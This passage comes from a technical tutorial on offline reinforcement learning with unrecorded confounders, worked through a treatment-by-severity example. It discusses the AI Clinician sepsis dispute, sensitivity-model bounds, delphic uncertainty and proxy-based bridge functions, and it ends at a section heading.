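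$$\text{treated: }0.1\cdot0.95+0.9\cdot0.60=0.635,\qquad\text{untreated: }0.9\cdot0.90+0.1\cdot0.40=0.85$$

The doctors treat half of all patients, so the recorded propensities are 0.5 and overlap looks perfect. With 10,000 patients per option and 95 percent confidence, the usual penalty for a single decision is about 0.015. The lower estimates of survival are 0.62 with treatment and 0.835 without it, so the pessimistic learner withholds treatment from everyone. Survival falls from 0.7425 under the doctors to 0.65. A hospital that treated the lower estimate as a guarantee would have expected at least 0.835.

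A heavier penalty would not change the choice, because both options have the same number of records and the penalty lowers their estimates equally. Restricting the learner to logged actions would not help either, since both actions are common in the data. Recording severity would change the choice. The same 20,000 patients include 1,000 treated mild cases and 1,000 untreated severe ones. For mild cases, the lower estimates become 0.90 with treatment and 0.88 without it. For severe cases, they become 0.58 with treatment and 0.35 without it. The learner therefore treats everyone.

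### Why the penalty misses the error

The log and the decision call for two different averages over the hidden variable $u$, which is severity here. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write them as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]=\sum_u\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a)]=\sum_u\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s)$$

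The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action to $a$ whatever the value of $u$. The bias $B(a)$ is the first average minus the second. With only two levels of severity, it is a product of two differences:

$$B(\text{treat})=(0.60-0.95)(0.9-0.5)=-0.14$$

$$B(\text{withhold})=(0.40-0.90)(0.1-0.5)=+0.20$$

The left factor is the effect of severity on survival. The right factor is the share of severe cases among patients who received the option, minus the share of severe cases among all patients. Neither factor depends on the number of records.

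Adding this bias to the one-line proof of the pessimistic guarantee shows what remains of it. Let $r(a)$ be true survival under action $a$ and $b(a)$ the penalty. If every logged average lies within its penalty of the value it would approach in an unlimited log, the chosen action $\hat a$ satisfies

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a)-\big[B(\hat a)-B(a)\big]$$

Without confounding, the chosen action's penalty drops out of the guarantee. Confounding biases that action's estimate, and the bias stays in the guarantee. A learner that chooses actions with high estimates also tends to choose ones with a large positive bias. In the example, the term in brackets is 0.34, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of that size however large the log is, although the actual shortfall is 0.125.

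More data can even turn a valid certificate into a false one:

| Patients per option | Penalty | Lower estimate, treated | Lower estimate, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.62 | 0.835 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.634 | 0.849 |
| True survival | | 0.775 | 0.65 |

These figures assume that the logged averages equal their expected values. With 50 patients per option, the penalty happens to be large enough to cover the bias, so the lower estimate for withholding treatment is just below the true value. As the log grows, the penalty shrinks and the estimate converges to the wrong value. A penalty that covered the bias at every sample size would need a limit on how strong the effects of unrecorded causes can be. Causal bounds and "delphic" uncertainty are based on this idea.

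The log alone does not determine that limit. In another hospital, the doctors might choose by tossing a coin, and treatment might really lower survival from 0.85 to 0.635. Both hospitals would produce the same kind of log, so an algorithm given only the log cannot distinguish between them.

Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, prove a general version for single decisions whose rewards depend linearly on features, some of which are missing from the log. Even with unlimited data, regression on the recorded features mixes their effects with those of the hidden features. For treatment in the severity example, the mixture is $0.95-0.35\cdot0.9=0.635$, where −0.35 is the effect of severity and 0.9 is the share of severe cases among treated patients.

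A confounded log can still be useful if the hidden feature is later observed. If the hospital starts recording severity and learns that 90 percent of treated patients are severe, the old log supplies one equation linking the unknown survival rates of severe and non-severe patients under treatment. Tennenholtz and colleagues use such equations to reduce the number of new trials a learner needs.

### Copying doctors who saw more

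Imitation seems the safest fallback when value estimates are unreliable. In this example, a program that copies the doctors' recorded frequencies treats half the patients, chosen at random. The table compares each policy's true value with the value calculated from the log.

| Policy | Survival calculated from the log | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Copy the recorded frequencies | 0.7425 | 0.7125 |
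| Treat everyone | 0.635 | 0.775 |
| The doctors | 0.7425 | 0.7425 |

The program treats as many patients as the doctors do, but fewer of them are severe cases. Treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. The program lowers the treated share of severe patients from 90 to 50 percent, which reduces their survival by 8 points, and raises the treated share of mild patients from 10 to 50 percent, which increases their survival by 2 points. Average survival falls by 3 points.

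Importance weighting cannot detect this loss. The program's probability of treatment equals the recorded propensity, so every patient gets a weight of 1 and the estimate is the doctors' survival rate. More data would make the program match the recorded frequencies more closely, but would not bring its results closer to the doctors'.

An unrecorded cause weakens guarantees that use the current policy as a safe starting point. Laroche and colleagues, for instance, copy the current policy wherever the log has too few examples. If the doctors' decisions depend on unrecorded information, the software cannot carry out their policy, and the policy it copies instead may already be worse than current practice. In this example, copying still does better than pessimism, but treating everyone would do better than either, even though it looks worst in the log.

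### A recorded variable that the software cannot use

Sometimes the missing variable is in the log but will be unavailable when the software makes decisions. The law may forbid using a patient's income, or a specialist may grade severity only after the patient has left. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, call these variables runtime confounders.

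An analyst may be tempted to delete the column, since the new policy can't use it anyway. Deleting it turns a log with no hidden confounder into one that has one. Kim and colleagues keep the variable in the analysis but leave it out of the policy. For a single decision, with $x$ the information available at deployment and $u$ the rest, each patient's weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x,u)}$$

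The numerator describes what the software will do with the information it has. The denominator describes what the doctors did with everything they knew.

Suppose the log in the severity example includes severity, and the hospital wants to know what would happen if it treated everyone. The 1,000 treated mild patients each get a weight of $1/0.1=10$, and the 9,000 treated severe patients each get $1/0.9\approx1.11$. The estimate is

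$$\frac{1{,}000\cdot10\cdot0.95+9{,}000\cdot1.11\cdot0.60}{20{,}000}\approx0.775$$

which is correct. If the analyst had deleted severity, every treated patient would have had a weight of 2, and the estimate would have been 0.635. The correct weights are less even, so the effective sample size is about 3,600 instead of 10,000.

Including the variable in the analysis corrects the estimates, but the deployed policy still can't use it. In the example this doesn't reduce survival, because the best policy treats everyone. If treatment instead lowered survival in mild cases to 0.85, the best policy would treat only severe cases, and average survival would be 0.75. Software without access to severity could reach at most 0.725, by treating everyone. Kim and colleagues show how to estimate this gap from the log, which can help a hospital decide whether measuring the variable is worth the expense.

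They tested their method on simulated sequences of five decisions, with 8,000 trajectories and three variables withheld at deployment. Without confounding, it learned policies about as good as those of a method that discarded the three variables. As confounding grew, the discarding method's policies got worse, and its 95 percent confidence intervals missed the true value far too often. The new method's results stayed close to those of a method that had access to every variable.

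In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, both methods learned similarly good policies, so keeping the withheld variables in the analysis made little difference. Knowing the disease subtype at deployment still raised the value by about 6 points, while the other five withheld variables added almost nothing. A variable can therefore be useful for decisions even when omitting it from the analysis causes little bias. The method also assumes that the log contains every important confounder, so it can't correct for a variable that nobody recorded.

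### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A well-known warning about hospital records comes from work on prediction rather than treatment choice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts an earlier project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

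Pneumonia patients with asthma really did have a lower risk than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they received aggressive treatment. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the care that made their risk low.

Here the record included asthma, but the model left out the treatment that asthma led to. Counting records would not have revealed the danger, because a log with many surviving asthma patients supports a confident prediction of low risk. But if the log listed intensive care as an action, a pessimistic learner would have few examples of asthma patients treated at home and would penalize that option. Pessimism can therefore help when some patients rarely received a treatment, as long as the record shows who received it.

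The researchers found the rule because they could read it. A less transparent model could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment involves many decisions and a constant risk of confounding by severity. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), trained the AI Clinician on about 17,000 intensive care admissions. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and considered 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour period. The reward was +100 for survival and -100 for death.

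The system had two safeguards similar to pessimism. The researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and from 500 candidate models they chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its policy's value. They tested it on about 79,000 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the learned policy 84.5. The learned policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while the doctors used them 17 percent of the time. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality.

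If the score of 84.5 points were accurate, at most about 8 percent of patients would die, compared with the 16 percent who actually died in the hospital. A claim that changing two treatments would reduce deaths that much needs strong evidence.

#### Evidence from the same kind of data

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had examined this kind of evidence a few months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the database on which the AI Clinician was trained. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were coauthors.

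The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so an algorithm without data on untreated ones may estimate that an untried option is better. An uncertainty penalty can correct this error because untreated severe cases are rare, but it cannot correct a comparison between two common doses if doctors gave the higher one to patients who looked sicker in ways they didn't record.

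Evaluation was also difficult. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

One importance-weighting method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the doctors' policy and the learned one. Its estimate for the never-treat policy used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. "Treat no one" ranks first in the severity example for the same reason.

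Gottesman and colleagues also examined plots of mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses. These plots are often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two match. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone produced similar curves, because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small on the scale of the plot. Low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations is therefore weak evidence that following those recommendations would save lives.

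Simplifying the records can also create hidden causes. A measurement that influenced the doctors may be in the database but disappear when the software puts different patients in the same state. When the researchers repeated their grouping of patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

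#### The dispute over the zero-drug policy

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a zero-drug policy had outperformed the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models. They argued that the evaluation ignored difficult cases, because patients whose treatment differed from the learned policy received almost no weight. Their own version of the AI Clinician recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

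They also criticize the four-hour periods because these can hide a specific confounder. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure may collapse, a doctor may give a vasopressor in response, and the blood pressure may recover. The summary can then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, but not the collapse that led to the decision.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for patients. They agreed that four-hour time steps were coarse, but objected that the critics' version used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. That makes the example of the untreated patient poor evidence about the original system.

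The AI Clinician's developers replied that the zero-drug policy's high value came from the healthiest patients, the only ones who received no drugs. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave, which is good evidence that it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But patients whose treatment happens to match any policy may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways, so the AI Clinician's estimated value has the same weakness as the zero-drug policy's.

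They also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This supports positivity in those states but doesn't address ignorability. As another check, they simulated patients under the doctors' policy and predicted a mortality of 22.47 percent, almost exactly the actual 22.5 percent. A confounded model can pass this test. In the severity example, a model fitted to the log gives the exact survival rate under the doctors' policy but the wrong rates for treating everyone and for treating no one.

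The original study tried to remove one confounder. When doctors judge further treatment futile, they may stop vasopressors shortly before a patient dies, so the researchers excluded patients whose treatment seemed to have ended for this reason. But they identified these cases partly by the patient's death, which is another form of selection by outcome. The rule would also exclude a patient who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early.

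Some of the AI Clinician's developers had already warned about unrecorded causes in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which they wrote with Gottesman, Johansson and other researchers. Its first question for readers is whether the algorithm has access to all the variables that influenced the decisions. The researchers conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments.

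### Sepsis research in 2025 and 2026

Later systems still rely mainly on historical records. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that finds 100 similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. If doctors gave that treatment to patients who were healthier in unrecorded ways, the recommendation has the same bias as in the severity example.

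The importance-weighted estimate for 6,928 patients was 2.97 points higher for the system than for the original doctors, with a 95 percent interval from 1.22 to 4.61. For complex cases with abnormal results in several organ systems, the estimate was 2.98 points lower for the system, although the interval included zero.

The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians a set of complex cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the system's advice. The system recommended a top-rated treatment 31.8 percent of the time, while physicians without advice chose one 47.1 percent of the time. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than physicians without advice but far better than always following it would have been. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar treatment instead.

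The case descriptions included physical examinations and imaging from patients' notes, which the system did not use. The experiment did not test whether this information explains the difference, but such information influences doctors and is missing from many logs.

The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure, should receive vasopressin in addition to norepinephrine. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), the learned strategy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice.

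*ABC's of AI* (2026) advises caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Pooled randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a 95 percent interval from 0.87 to 1.04. But the paper notes that some trial subgroups and observational studies support the idea that timing matters. Patients who receive vasopressin early may differ from those who receive it late in ways the records don't show, so a larger log would not settle whether timing matters.

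The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial (2025) compares starting vasopressin at a total vasopressor dose of 0.1, measured as the equivalent amount of norepinephrine, with starting it at 0.4. The trial randomly assigns the strategy to whole hospitals, which switch between the two, so a patient's unrecorded severity does not determine which strategy the hospital is using. Doctors can still depart from the assigned threshold when a patient needs something else.

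## Guarantees that allow for unrecorded causes

The vasopressin trial randomizes treatment so that unrecorded severity doesn't bias the comparison, but a hospital that has only an old log can't do this. To get a valid lower estimate, someone has to assume a limit on how far the logged averages could be from the true ones. A weaker assumption allows a larger gap, so it requires a lower estimate.

### Assuming the worst about everyone else

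In the severity example, doctors mostly treated severe cases, but the record omits severity. Half the patients received treatment, and 63.5 percent of them survived. Nobody knows how the other half would have done with treatment, but their survival rate cannot be below zero. If everyone were treated, average survival would therefore be at least

$$0.5\cdot0.635+0.5\cdot0=0.3175$$

The same reasoning gives a floor of $0.5\cdot0.85=0.425$ for treating no one. Both floors are valid because they are below the true values, 0.775 and 0.65. Neither floor depends on why the doctors made their choices. With 20,000 patients, allowing for sampling error would lower each floor by only about one percentage point.

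Yet the worse option has the higher floor. A learner that picks the option with the higher floor therefore treats no one, as the ordinary pessimistic learner did, but survival now stays above the certified level. The doctors treated exactly half the patients, so each floor is half the logged average and the options rank the same as in the log. More generally, an option's floor is the share of all patients who received it and survived, which favors options the doctors chose often. A treatment they gave to one patient in ten cannot have a floor above 0.10, even if every recipient lived.

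The corresponding ceilings are 0.8175 and 0.925. Treating everyone instead of no one could therefore change survival by −61 to +39 percentage points. With two options and outcomes between 0 and 1, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so worst-case reasoning alone can never establish which option is better.

### The causal Bellman equation

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this calculation to sequences of decisions. Their lower bound $\underline Q$ on the best achievable value satisfies

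$$\underline Q(s,a)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\Big(\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a\big]\Big)+\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')\Big)$$

where $\tilde r$ is the average logged reward and $r_{\min}$ the lowest possible one. The first part is the ordinary Bellman target, which counts only for the share of cases that took the action. For the rest, the equation assumes the lowest reward followed by the worst possible next state. The policy that maximizes this bound does at least as well in the real environment as the bound indicates, because the real environment cannot be worse than the worst one compatible with the log.

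The bound's usefulness depends on how bad the worst next state can be. In intensive care, the worst next state is death. Suppose the only reward is 1 for survival and every recommended dose has a propensity of 0.9. The bound then shrinks by at least a tenth at each decision, so over a week of 42 decisions it cannot exceed 0.012. In many games, a player who does badly loses a point or a life and keeps playing, so the bound can stay informative over more decisions.

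The equation also assumes that the hidden cause is drawn anew at each step. Severe illness usually lasts for many steps, so hospital data in which severity is the hidden cause would need a different argument.

#### Atari games with part of the screen hidden

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim tested the idea on twelve Atari games. A trained demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learner saw it with some areas masked. In the table-tennis game Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. Because the learner could not see the opponent, center shots looked better to it than they were.

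The comparison used DQN, a standard version of Q-learning with a neural network. One DQN learned from the demonstrator's play and another from its own play on the masked screen. These are some of the average scores after a million steps:

| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's play | Causal version, demonstrator's play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
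| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |

In Pong, random play scores −20.7, so ordinary DQN learned nothing useful from an almost perfect player. The causal version learned to follow the ball and place it in a corner the built-in opponent could not reach. It beat ordinary DQN in all twelve games and the demonstrator in seven.

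Confounding may not explain all of these large differences. The DQN that learned from its own play had no confounded data and still failed, beginning to improve only after about three million steps, so the masked games are hard even without confounding. The causal update also gives a low target to every action that the demonstrator did not take at that moment, much as conservative Q-learning pushes down the values of unlogged actions. None of the DQN versions in the main comparison was pessimistic, so ordinary pessimism may account for part of the gain. The learner also kept collecting new examples from the demonstrator during training, which is impossible with a fixed log.

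Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) compare their method with conservative Q-learning in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*. They gave a simulated one-legged robot offline data from an agent that could sense the angle of its thigh joint, which the robot could not. Using values from conservative Q-learning as hints did not solve the problem. They stress that hidden confounding and poor coverage of actions are separate issues. Their method reverses the causal equation to obtain an upper bound, which guides a robot that continues to learn by trial and error, so it gives no lower bound on the performance of a policy learned entirely from a log.

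### Limiting how much the hidden cause could matter

The worst-case floors allow for doctors who could foresee every patient's outcome perfectly. An analyst who finds this implausible can limit how strongly the hidden cause influenced the doctors. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use a limit from statistics called the marginal sensitivity model. Let $e(s)$ be the recorded propensity of treatment and $e(s,u)$ the propensity once the hidden cause $u$ is known. In the version that Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, adopt, the model requires

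$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e(s,u)/(1-e(s,u))}{e(s)/(1-e(s))}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

$\Gamma=1$ means no hidden confounding, and an infinite $\Gamma$ puts no limit on it. In the severity example, the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1. The true odds are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so the right value of $\Gamma$ is 9.

This limit narrows the range because it restricts how different the untreated patients can be. By Bayes' rule, death under treatment can be at most nine times rarer among the patients who went untreated than among those who were treated, and the same is true of survival. Of the treated patients, 63.5 percent survived and 36.5 percent died. At least 7.1 percent of the untreated patients would therefore have survived with treatment, and at least 4.1 percent would have died. Average survival if everyone were treated is then between

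$$0.5\cdot0.635+0.5\cdot0.071\approx0.35\quad\text{and}\quad0.5\cdot0.635+0.5\cdot0.959\approx0.80$$

The same calculation for other values of $\Gamma$ gives these ranges:

| Limit on the odds, $\Gamma$ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.78–0.89 |
| 9 | 0.35–0.80 | 0.47–0.92 |
| No limit | 0.32–0.82 | 0.43–0.93 |
| True survival | 0.775 | 0.65 |

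With $\Gamma=2$, the ranges do not overlap, so the log seems to be proof that withholding treatment is better. But both ranges miss the true value, and one cannot tell from the log that 2 is too low. The ranges begin to overlap when $\Gamma$ is about 2.4, and both contain the true value once $\Gamma$ reaches about 4.3. This is below 9 because severity only partly determines who survives.

#### Choosing the limit

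Analysts often calibrate $\Gamma$ by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. If leaving out age changes the odds by at most a factor of 2, they might assume that no unrecorded variable would change them by more. That assumption would be wrong in the severity example, because the missing variable is the one the doctors cared about most.

Outside evidence can help in choosing $\Gamma$. In a study of job training, Jin, Xu and colleagues used the random assignment of eligibility to calculate separate bounds on the program's effect. They chose the smallest $\Gamma$ whose lower bound was no higher than the experimental one. A method that ignored hidden confounding recommended training for almost everyone. As they allowed for more confounding, their method concentrated its recommendations on people with more education and lower previous earnings.

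A cautious method can recommend more treatment than an ordinary one. In data on Head Start, an American preschool program, the ordinary method recommended enrolling no children, while the robust method gave priority to those with lower family incomes and less educated mothers. Nobody knows the best policy in either case, so these results show that allowing for confounding can change a recommendation, but not that the new recommendation is better.

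### Doing no worse than current practice

Even with the correct $\Gamma$ of 9, choosing the higher floor means treating no one, because 0.47 is higher than 0.35. Kallus and Zhou instead compare each candidate policy directly with a baseline, such as the current standard of care. They choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\text{worlds within }\Gamma}\;\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\big]$$

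where $\pi_0$ is the baseline. A change is worthwhile only if it helps in every world that the log and the limit allow.

The doctors' policy is a convenient baseline because its average survival, 0.7425, can be computed directly from the log. Treating everyone changes care only for the patients the doctors left untreated. With $\Gamma=9$, it could lower average survival by up to 39 percentage points or raise it by up to 5. Treating no one changes care only for the patients the doctors treated, and could lower survival by up to 27 points or raise it by up to 17. Neither change is certain to help, nor is any random mixture of the two, so the rule keeps the doctors' policy. This is better than treating no one, but it misses the 3 points that treating everyone would actually gain.

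Keeping the doctors leaves the decision with people who can see how ill the patients are, but Kallus and Zhou's formal method requires a baseline that software can carry out from the record, such as a written guideline. With the same log and the same $\Gamma$, the method can lead to opposite policies, depending on the guideline the hospital starts with. If the guideline is to treat no one, the rule keeps it, and survival is 0.65. If it is to treat everyone, the rule keeps that too, and survival is 0.775.

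Jin, Xu and colleagues explain that maximizing the floor compares the lower limit under treatment to the lower limit under no treatment. Maximizing the worst-case improvement over no treatment is stricter, because it compares the lower limit under treatment to the *upper* limit under no treatment. The two rules agree when $\Gamma=1$ but can disagree when there is hidden confounding, so a pessimistic method needs to specify which of the two it maximizes.

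#### What the guarantee requires

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This holds because the method may choose the baseline itself, whose improvement is zero whatever the unrecorded causes are, so it never has to accept a policy with a negative worst-case improvement. If the calculated worst-case improvement is well above zero, the new policy is very likely better than the baseline.

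This extends safe policy improvement to confounded logs, but the proof requires the true propensities to lie within the limit that $\Gamma$ sets. It also requires each option to have some minimum propensity even when the hidden outcome is taken into account. If doctors never treated a kind of patient whom only they could recognize, this second condition would fail even if the recorded propensities were well above zero.

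The original bounds are also wider than necessary. Kallus and Zhou require the weights of treated patients to average out correctly only over the whole population, although the true weights must do so within every recorded state. Jin, Xu and colleagues use the narrower bounds that follow from the stricter requirement to avoid some needless caution. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also develops a sharper estimator, which performed best in its simulations as confounding grew. When only a minority of cases are likely to be confounded, Kallus and Zhou suggest narrowing the bounds by also limiting the total deviation from the recorded propensities.

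Kallus and Zhou's main case study concerns hormone therapy after menopause. In the Women's Health Initiative, an observational study found 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones. The parallel randomized trial found more heart disease in the hormone group, and that part of the trial was stopped early. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on partly simulated data from the observational study and tested them on the trial data. Ordinary methods learned harmful policies, while the robust method could improve on the baseline. Few hospitals have trial data on the same treatment for such a test, and those that do may not need the observational data.

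### Disagreement between possible worlds

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, try to measure the ambiguity without setting a limit on the odds. They define a compatible world as a complete account of the hidden cause and its influence on doctors and outcomes that reproduces the distribution of the logged data. Compatible worlds can assign different values to the same new policy, a variation they call delphic uncertainty.

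If $w$ is a world and $\theta$ the parameters of a value model within it, the total variance of a value estimate splits into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w,\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid\theta,w)\big]}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w])\big]}_{\text{too little data}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

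More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which an ordinary uncertainty penalty is meant to measure. Delphic uncertainty remains however large the dataset becomes, because the compatible worlds, which differ in their unrecorded causes, all fit the larger dataset equally well.

In practice, Pace and colleagues train several models with different structures and starting assumptions. Each model infers a hidden variable for every patient and uses it to predict both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. The variance $u_d(s,a)$ of their value estimates then becomes an extra penalty in conservative Q-learning:

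$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)-\lambda\,u_d(s,a)$$

#### Which worlds to include

The severity example shows how much depends on the choice of worlds. All three of these fit its log:

| World | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors chose by tossing a coin | 0.635 | 0.85 |
| Doctors mostly treated severe cases | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| Doctors spared patients whom the drug would have harmed | 0.40 | 0.85 |

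With only the first two worlds, the variance is 0.0049 for treating everyone and 0.01 for treating no one. Subtracting 50 times these variances from the logged averages gives 0.39 and 0.35, so the learner correctly treats everyone. Adding the third world changes the penalized values to −0.56 and 0.41, so the learner treats no one. All three worlds are consistent with the log, so it is impossible to tell from the log which set of worlds is right.

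A variance is also not a bound, because if all the models make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the penalty is small. Pace and colleagues model only a subset of the compatible worlds and leave open how best to approximate the full set. Their method therefore has no guarantee like Kallus and Zhou's.

#### Results on intensive care records

The experiments are still encouraging. In a simulation of sepsis, the doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes, but the learner's data omitted the diagnosis. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects this hidden variable confounded. This uncertainty grew as the confounding got stronger, and more data did not remove it.

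Pace and colleagues also used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. They deliberately removed some variables from the training data, then used them to evaluate the learned policies. Higher scores are better, and most of the 95 percent intervals extend about one point either way:

| Variables removed | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
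| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Surgical status | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped most when the missing variable strongly influenced treatment, and did not help when no variable was removed. It did not make up for the missing information. The method lost 5.4 points when all 14 variables were removed, compared with 8.9 for conservative Q-learning without the penalty.

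Six clinicians also compared the policies' recommendations for simulated patients without knowing which method had produced them, and their rankings supported the new method in confounded settings. The numerical scores are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they correct for the variables that the researchers removed but not for anything the hospital never recorded. A hospital whose hidden variables are really missing could not run this evaluation to choose $\lambda$.

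### Recovering the truth from traces of the hidden cause

Sometimes the record contains traces of the hidden cause, called proxies. If the proxies are good enough, an analyst can calculate a policy's true value instead of a range of possible values. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with two proxies for each decision, usually an earlier observation and the current one.

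Suppose every patient in the severity example has two imperfect tests before treatment. Each is positive in 80 percent of severe cases and 20 percent of mild ones, and the two results are unrelated among equally ill patients. The log then shows the following for treated patients:

| First test | Second test positive | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78.4% | 60.9% |
| Negative | 61.5% | 70.8% |

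The method looks for a bridge function $b$, which assigns a number to each result of the second test so that the averages match survival in both rows:

$$0.784\,b(+)+0.216\,b(-)=0.609,\qquad0.615\,b(+)+0.385\,b(-)=0.708$$

The solution is about 0.48 for a positive result and 1.07 for a negative one. Half of *all* patients have a positive second test, so the average over everyone is 0.775, which is exactly the survival rate if everyone were treated, even though nobody recorded severity. As with the bridge functions for missing rewards, individual values such as 1.07 can lie outside the possible range as long as their averages are right.

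Lu and colleagues solve such equations backward through a sequence of decisions. With limited data, many bridge functions fit almost equally well, so their algorithm, P3O, keeps all those that fit well enough. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them implies and picks the policy with the highest score. They prove that the chosen policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, even if the log covers only the best policy. Because the proxies remove the bias, pessimism only has to handle sampling error, which it was designed to do.

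The calculation relies on assumptions about severity that the log cannot confirm, because it doesn't contain severity:

- The first test must have no connection with survival or the second test except through severity and the treatment.
- The doctors must respond to severity itself and not to the result of the second test. In intensive care this is a strong requirement, because doctors constantly react to the readings in front of them.
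- The tests must distinguish all the relevant hidden states. A test with two results cannot separate three levels of severity.

Weak proxies also make the answer unstable, as an uninformative next state did for missing rewards.

### Using accidents that changed the treatment

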